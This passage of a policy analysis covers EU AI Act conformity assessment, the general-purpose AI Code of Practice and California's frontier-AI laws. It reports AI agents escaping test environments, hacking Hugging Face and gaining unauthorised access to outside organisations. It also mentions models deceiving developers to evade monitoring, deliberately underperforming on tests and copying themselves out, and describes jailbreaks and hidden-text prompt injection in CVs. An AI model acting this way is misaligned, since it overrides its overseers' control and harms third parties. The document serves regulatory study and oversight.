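Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the process so far. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. An existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, could not replace it because the European Commission considers that the ISO standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

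A developer that follows the standard EN 18286 can show that it has a testing procedure and has made a manager responsible for it. It gains no presumption that its system is accurate, robust or secure, because other standards cover those requirements and the Commission has not yet cited them. A company with excellent procedures can still sell a tool that applicants easily manipulate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it says, "This standard changes everything".

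The lack of standards matters most for biometrics. Point 1 of Annex III covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories by their biometric data, or recognise their emotions. A developer may use internal control for these systems only if it has fully applied standards or common specifications for the Act's technical requirements. EN 18286 does not cover those requirements, so until standards or common specifications that do are available, a company that sells software for reading shoppers' emotions must go to a notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

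Because the standards are late, the rules for biometrics are stricter now than they may eventually be. Once the standards exist, a developer that follows them can choose to have no outside assessment.

### Which products face outside assessment

For products, the AI Act borrows the procedures of existing safety laws. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures for each kind of product. Most of the laws draw on a common set of eight "modules", labelled A to H, some of which have variants. Four examples show how much they differ:

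- In module A, the manufacturer checks its own product.
- In module B, a notified body examines the product's design. The manufacturer must combine this with another module that covers production.
- In module C, which always follows module B, the manufacturer ensures that each unit matches the approved design.
- In module H, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system. The variant H1 adds an examination of the design.

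Annex VII of the AI Act largely mirrors module H1. According to the mapping, few of the borrowed laws offer H1, but every other module is available for at least some products.

A product's assessment procedure also determines whether the AI inside it is high-risk, because Article 6(1) covers only products that need an outside assessment. The table gives the results for some of the products that Jacobs and colleagues mapped.

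| Product | When its own law requires outside assessment | Status of AI used as a safety component |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts, cableways and gas appliances | Always | High-risk |
| Protective equipment | Always, except for gear against minimal risks | High-risk, with the same exception |
| Medical devices | From class IIa upwards, and partly for some class I devices | High-risk where the law requires outside assessment |
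| Custom-made medical devices | Only for class III implants | High-risk only in class III implants |
| Toys | Only if the manufacturer has not applied harmonised toy standards | High-risk, on the reading that Jacobs and colleagues defend |

Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in a toy can be high-risk, although a literal reading of Article 6(1) would exclude it because a manufacturer that follows toy standards needs no outside assessment. Article 43(3) allows manufacturers of high-risk products to avoid an outside assessment by following standards, provided that they follow AI standards too. That rule would have no purpose if the option of following standards already took a product out of the high-risk category.

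In the preamble to its 2026 amendment, the European Union explained that the words "required to undergo" an outside assessment do not take away a manufacturer's choice of procedure. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still rely on standards where the law covering that product allows it. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains AI.

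The manufacturer has that freedom only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. Most of the AI standards do not exist yet. The manufacturer of a ride-on toy car that uses AI to brake before it hits something could therefore follow every toy standard and still need an outside assessment, even though using AI does not by itself trigger one.

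The amendment narrowed the product category in another way. Some products need an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as interference with radio signals. The need for that assessment no longer makes the AI in these products high-risk.

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the machinery rules now determine who checks a machine. According to Jacobs and colleagues, those rules require an outside body to assess machine-learning components that perform a safety function and can change their own behaviour. The new AI requirements for machinery must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Until AI standards for machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

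The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where the remaining product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. In those cases, it can limit the matching duties under the Act. A notified body would then have less to check under the Act, but the product law's requirements would still apply.

### Why borrowed product-safety procedures can miss the risks of AI

Jacobs and colleagues make two main criticisms. The first is that the product laws the AI Act borrows rank products by traditional hazards, and most of those laws were written without considering the hazards AI might add. A product that was safe enough for its manufacturer to check alone may become more dangerous when software takes over a safety function. The AI Act nevertheless keeps the old ranking, even though, according to its own preamble, machines and medical devices with AI may pose risks that the sector's law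 does not address.

Custom-made medical devices are their clearest example. Software made for an individual patient belongs to class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, if it informs treatment decisions that could cause death. But it is not an implant, so the medical device law requires no outside assessment. The AI inside it is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), and the Act's duties on testing and documentation do not apply, nor does its outside check. Jacobs and colleagues think lawmakers probably did not intend this result and call for an urgent correction, which the 2026 amendment did not make.

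The other criticism is that under modules B, C, F and G, nobody has to audit the manufacturer's quality management system. A single examination can work well for a gas valve, because later valves of the same design should behave in the same way. It is less informative about an AI system that keeps learning, or whose behaviour is hard to predict from its design. For example, feedback from users could gradually make a system biased after it has passed. Jacobs and colleagues argue that for such systems the assessor also needs to know how the company detects and handles unexpected behaviour, and has to return to check whether the company follows its own procedures.

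The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after sale. A model that the manufacturer freezes before release will not change, but the people and conditions it is used with may. A notified body that examines only the frozen model cannot tell whether the company would notice if the model's performance got worse.

Jacobs and colleagues finished their analysis before the final amendment, when only the Commission's proposal was available. The proposal would have added an audit of the quality management system for products, but deleted the rule that notified bodies must examine the AI system's technical file and, where necessary, test the system. For products under module H, an assessor could then have approved the company's procedures without assessing the AI itself.

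The European Union avoided this problem in the final text by adding the audit and follow-up visits from Annex VII and keeping the rules on the technical file, testing and access to the model. On paper, this answers most of the criticism about what a notified body examines. But the added rules describe work by a notified body, and the amendment does not explain how they apply to a manufacturer that has validly chosen to assess its product without one.

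The criticism about classification still stands, because a better procedure does not help with a product that is never classified as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues also warn manufacturers that the CE marking does not protect them from liability if a product causes harm, so a company that passes a narrow assessment may still be sued over problems the assessor missed.

### The shortage of notified bodies

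Outside assessment works only if enough organisations can do it. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, October 2025) reported that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, had warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" AI regulation. Team-NB has an interest because its members want the work, but they have also been through a similar designation process under the medical device laws.

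The delay starts with national governments, because a testing company cannot become a notified body until its state has an authority to designate it. EU states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that apply the Act, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, rated the arrangements as clear in 9 states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6.

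In a later statement, Team-NB predicted that designation procedures for AI might begin only in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half for authorities to designate notified bodies, and for those bodies to assess the devices, before the duties on products apply in August 2028. Team-NB considers it unlikely that both will happen in time and expects bottlenecks towards the end. It adds that late standards make the assessments more complex. It does not say how many bodies had been designated by the time of the statement.

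Under the 2026 amendment, an organisation that needs designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application where the product law provides for one. The amendment also allows notified bodies that already work under a product law to assess the AI in those products before they have an AI designation, if their state has checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028.

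It is unclear how long this temporary power lasts. In the preamble, the European Union described it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties on products begin, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. A notified body still waiting for designation in spring 2028 would have to stop just as demand peaked if the preamble prevails, but could arguably continue until the authority decided if the article's wording does.

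New codes will define what each notified body is competent to assess. One set covers the product or biometric use, and another covers the technology, such as systems that process images, generative AI or AI agents. A notified body that wants to assess emotion recognition from video would need to show competence in both emotion recognition and image processing. This should stop a body that specialises in lifts from approving a face-recognition system only because it holds an AI designation. It could also leave very few bodies able to assess unusual combinations.

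### The new dates and the exemption for existing designs

The European Union adopted the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Section A products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

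The preamble justifies the delay by pointing to the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, which would have left companies to prepare at greater cost and with less certainty. But the new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the duties will still begin and more biometric systems and products will need a notified body.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. A competitor that releases a similar tool two days later must meet every requirement first.

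The exemption gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid major changes. Avoiding them will be difficult for software developers, who update their products often. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool would probably count as a significant change, and correcting the layout of a menu would not, but the amendment does not define the line between them. A developer that wants to keep its exemption therefore has a reason to describe its updates as minor, and may put off an improvement that would make the tool safer.

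Developers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design never changes. A private employer's hiring tool has no such deadline.

### The AI Office's new role

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the general-purpose model inside them, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some of the model-based systems, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and certain systems from police and border authorities and financial institutions.

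If a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before it is sold, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The developer pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly. This gives the notified body a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the developer.

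Few systems are likely to take this route, because regulated products mostly stay with national authorities and biometric systems are the only others that can need an outside assessment. A typical case would be emotion-recognition software that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The AI Office has wider powers after a system is released. It can inspect a company's premises, order access to an AI system, and appoint independent experts and auditors. It can fine companies, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover to make them cooperate. If the developer of a large language model sold its own CV-screening tool, the AI Office could use these powers against it. Before the sale, the developer would still assess the tool without outside review, because hiring systems fall under internal control whichever authority supervises them.

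## EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the CV-screening tool, can perform many tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The AI Act regulates these models separately from high-risk systems and classifies them by capability rather than use. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of the most capable ones, called general-purpose models with systemic risk, must also attack their models to find weaknesses and record what they did.

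These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Which models carry the extra duties

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as those models improve.

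Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

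The rule is easy to apply because a developer can count the computing power used to train a model before testing it. But that count does not measure how dangerous the model is. A more efficient training method can produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a model can also gain ability by computing for longer each time it answers, which the training total does not include. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if it notices them.

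### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

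Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires developers of systemic-risk models to carry out adversarial testing. A developer that never did so would breach the article even if its model turned out to be safe. For a high-risk system built on such a model, Article 15 only implies that adversarial testing is required.

Drafting history may explain part of the difference. The Commission wrote its proposal for high-risk systems in 2021, and the Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). By then, large language models had made red teaming a familiar practice.

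Article 55 does not list the attacks to test, set a pass mark or require outside testers. It requires evaluation under "standardised protocols", but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. A voluntary code provides most of the missing detail.

### The safety framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, the only one that concerns systemic risk, sets out ten commitments for companies that sign (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

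A signatory must first write a safety framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A hypothetical tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The signatory must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

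The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. It must review the framework at least once a year after release, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate.

Before release, the company must also carry out a full risk assessment. Four risks are compulsory:

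- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity. Estimates can range from a probability distribution to a rating such as "moderate". The process amounts to a documented failure analysis, although the Code does not prescribe a method such as FMEA.

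The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for flawed tests and safeguards that might fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it must reduce them and repeat the assessment before proceeding. As with high-risk systems, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. A company that set its risk tiers too high could release a dangerous model without breaking its own framework, though it would have to justify those tiers to the AI Office.

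### The model report

The company must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report explains the company's decision to release the model. A developer of a high-risk system, by contrast, keeps its technical file and shows it to the authorities if they ask.

The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples.

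The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version with the reasons for proceeding. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is no riskier than a model already assessed.

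The public may see very little. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. As of early December 2026, no full model report appears to be public. It is also not publicly known how many reports the AI Office has received or whether it has found any inadequate. Some companies voluntarily publish safety documents, but outsiders cannot tell how these differ from what the AI Office receives.

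### How companies must evaluate their models

The Code requires evaluation results to be accurate under the test conditions (internal validity), to be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test (external validity), and to be repeatable by other researchers (reproducibility).

It also requires testers to draw out the model's full abilities. They must match the skill of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and they must give the model the tools it would have in real use. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test.

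If a model refuses to answer 98 of 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous, its refusals work against plain questions. The result doesn't show whether the model could answer correctly without its safeguards, or whether a clever attacker could get the answers. Under the Code, testers must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with as few safeguards as possible. The company must separately test how well its safeguards withstand attacks, such as jailbreaking (wording requests to get around the model's restrictions) or retraining the model to stop refusing.

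The Code calls for frequent red teaming of a company's network and physical security where appropriate, but lists it as only one possible method for evaluating the model itself. The Code's requirement for safeguards is firmer, because the more a company relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must attack that safeguard. Unlike Articles 15 and 55, this requirement links the amount of adversarial testing to the claim that the testing has to support.

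The Code also requires evaluation teams to have relevant expertise, adequate computing power and enough time. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations. The AI Office can compare a company's actual schedule with that figure.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk. Evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code sets no limit on fees, so it is unclear what share of its income an evaluator could earn from one developer before it became dependent. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report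 on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The Code allows a company to skip the outside evaluation in two situations.

**The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known feature that materially raises the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of a model the company has already assessed might qualify.

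The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. An older model can therefore serve as the reference even if it never had an outside evaluation. The company must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception should rarely help a company that releases its most powerful model yet, because the new model's higher scores would normally disqualify it.

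**The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the model report why it used the exception. But the company decides how much allowance to make, so a shortage of evaluators need not delay a release.

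Small companies can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but their size does not exempt them.

After release, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to versions with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

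These provisions come closer to independent scrutiny than the rules for most high-risk systems, but they fall short of a full independent audit. Outside evaluators assess the model, yet nobody outside the company has to judge whether its whole argument for release is sound. An evaluator that finds a serious weakness also cannot block the release, unlike a notified body, which can do so by refusing a certificate.

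### Incident reports and root causes

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
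| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the company only suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm. They match the deadlines for high-risk systems, except for the five-day category.

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A root-cause analysis can follow later. This analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what produced them, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. If an agent broke into another company's network, the developer would have to explain which instruction or goal led it to do so and why the safeguards failed, not just report that it had escaped.

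The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so a slow response postpones the deadline for the complete root-cause analysis.

### Who signed the Code and what a signature is worth

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also not on the list.

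Companies that do not sign the code of practice are still bound by Article 55, and the European Commission says they must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta, for example, could use a different method of adversarial testing but would have to persuade the AI Office that it was adequate.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. But the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Code also creates no presumption of conformity because, as the European Parliament points out, only harmonised standards can do so.

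In a dispute, a signatory can cite the Code but must still show that it complies with Article 55, because the burden of proof does not shift to the AI Office. This benefits safety, because the AI Office can object when a method that the Code allows has stopped working. It also means that the value of signing for developers depends on how the AI Office uses its discretion.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

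Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, another regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how developers must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may lead to a fine.

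The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he knows the requests first-hand but has clients with an interest in them.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Many of these questions follow the Code's commitments. If a company ignores a request, the Commission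 can send another and may then fine the company for failing to answer.

The requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

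On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Days later, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. Citing that report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. The news agency dpa-AFX also reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies.

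The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exclusion covers such incidents. If they are right, Article 55 requires developers to test their models adversarially but does not let the AI Office act when a model escapes during such a test.

The Code offers an argument for the opposite view, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the reach of the Act. Its signatories manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and reportable incidents include cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to outside systems. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model involved in the test was already on the market at the time, because the exclusion covers only work before release.

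Staffing will also limit what the AI Office can check. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A team of that size can read model reports and question companies, but it would struggle to repeat every leading developer's evaluations. By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced a fine or a corrective order under Article 55.

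### When a model becomes part of a high-risk system

When a company builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model, Article 53 requires the model's developer to provide it with documentation. The documentation must give the company a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help it comply with its own duties.

Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model can perform, its acceptable uses, its architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate it, and information about the training and testing data. It does not require test results. Annex XI covers evaluation results and, for systemic-risk models, adversarial testing, but providers give that documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The screening company has no right to it or to the model report.

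A software company that builds on another company's model could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without knowing which attacks succeeded. The model's developer could reply that Article 53 protects its trade secrets, and that details of successful attacks would help attackers. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the two companies may settle what the developer must disclose, but a small software company has little power to negotiate with a large developer. The software company can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a channel for companies in its position.

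Even full disclosure might not help much, because the two companies look for different failures.

| Question about the CV-screening tool | Must the model's developer test it? | Must the tool's developer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone build a biological weapon? | Yes, if it is a systemic-risk model | Only if this is a foreseeable risk of the tool |
| Does the tool score applicants accurately? | No | Yes |
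| Can hidden text in a CV change the ranking? | Not specifically for hiring | Yes, by implication |
| Does the model favour some surnames over others? | Only if it identifies discrimination as a systemic risk | Yes, as a risk to fundamental rights |

Hidden text in a CV is the clearest example of a problem that may go untested because the model's developer and the tool's developer could each reasonably consider it the other's job. The weakness is in the model, which fails to separate its instructions from the text it reads. The model's developer may concentrate on attacks that could cause large-scale harm and never test the model on a CV with hidden text. The tool's developer can run that test and add a filter, but usually cannot retrain the model to remove the weakness.

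Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, creates another gap. Suppose the screening company fine-tunes the model on its customers' past hiring decisions. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The screening company would use far less, so Article 55 would not apply to it. Yet fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and the original developer's adversarial tests would have covered a version that the tool no longer uses. The screening company would have to test the new version for risks in hiring, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to repeat the tests for systemic risks.

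## California and New York State: laws on frontier developers

California and New York regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models also use a computing threshold. The state laws cover only catastrophic risks, so they don't apply to a hiring tool that ranks applicants unfairly. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but neither specifies which tests to run or requires developers to hire an auditor.

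### SB 1047: the stricter bill that failed

In 2024, California came close to requiring much more of developers. Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (ten times the EU's threshold) at a cost above $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage.

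Before training a model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure would also have had to account for what others might do to the model later, such as removing its safeguards. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed it.

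Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model and record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It set no numerical pass mark. A court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

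From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, with access to unredacted documents. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and give the state attorney general the full report on request. The audit would have covered all of the developer's duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, so the auditor would almost certainly have had to ask whether the safeguards were good enough, as well as whether the company had followed its own plan.

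The attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to comply. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million.

### Why the governor vetoed it

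Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep pace with the technology.

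Newsom did not specifically criticise the audits or the test records, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied in a California State Senate press release that the companies' voluntary safety commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 reduces the burden on developers by dropping the vetoed bill's mandatory tests, audit and ban on dangerous releases. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although Newsom had objected that computing power is a poor guide to danger.

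### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The table compares it with the vetoed bill, using the text of the law on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Required, with records that others could use to repeat them | The developer describes its approach and summarises its assessments |
| Outside examination | Annual independent audit | The developer discloses how far it involved outside evaluators |
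| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed fines of up to $10 million. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum fine to address opponents' concerns.

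SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The operation count includes later fine-tuning, but the developer must have used that much computing itself, so a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model for use in hiring would not qualify.

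Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies when a model might do so;
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- the security of unreleased models;
- the risks from using models inside the company, including models that get around human oversight.

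The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

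A framework has the same purpose as a documented failure analysis, because it describes how the company finds catastrophic risks and what it does about them. But SB 53 does not prescribe a method or an acceptable level of risk. According to the Assembly committee, developers only have to state "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks.

Whenever a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and release date.

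In both documents, companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The duty to follow the framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. If a company promises in its framework to have outsiders test for biological risks before every major release, and it skips those tests once, the attorney general can sue. If it promises only to "consider" outside tests, it can consider them, decide against them and still comply.

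A company must review its framework every year and can change the commitments in it. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording appears to let a company weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change a few weeks later. The transparency report, due by the day of release, might reveal the change sooner.

### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers

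Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

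The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

These definitions leave out many near misses. For example, if nobody was hurt when the OpenAI agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and the damage stayed far below $1 billion, only the category on deception could apply. OpenAI would have had to report the escape only if the agent had deceived the company and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Assembly committee listed the narrower definition of incidents among the changes that addressed opposition to SB 53.

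Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports, because both are exempt from California's public records law.

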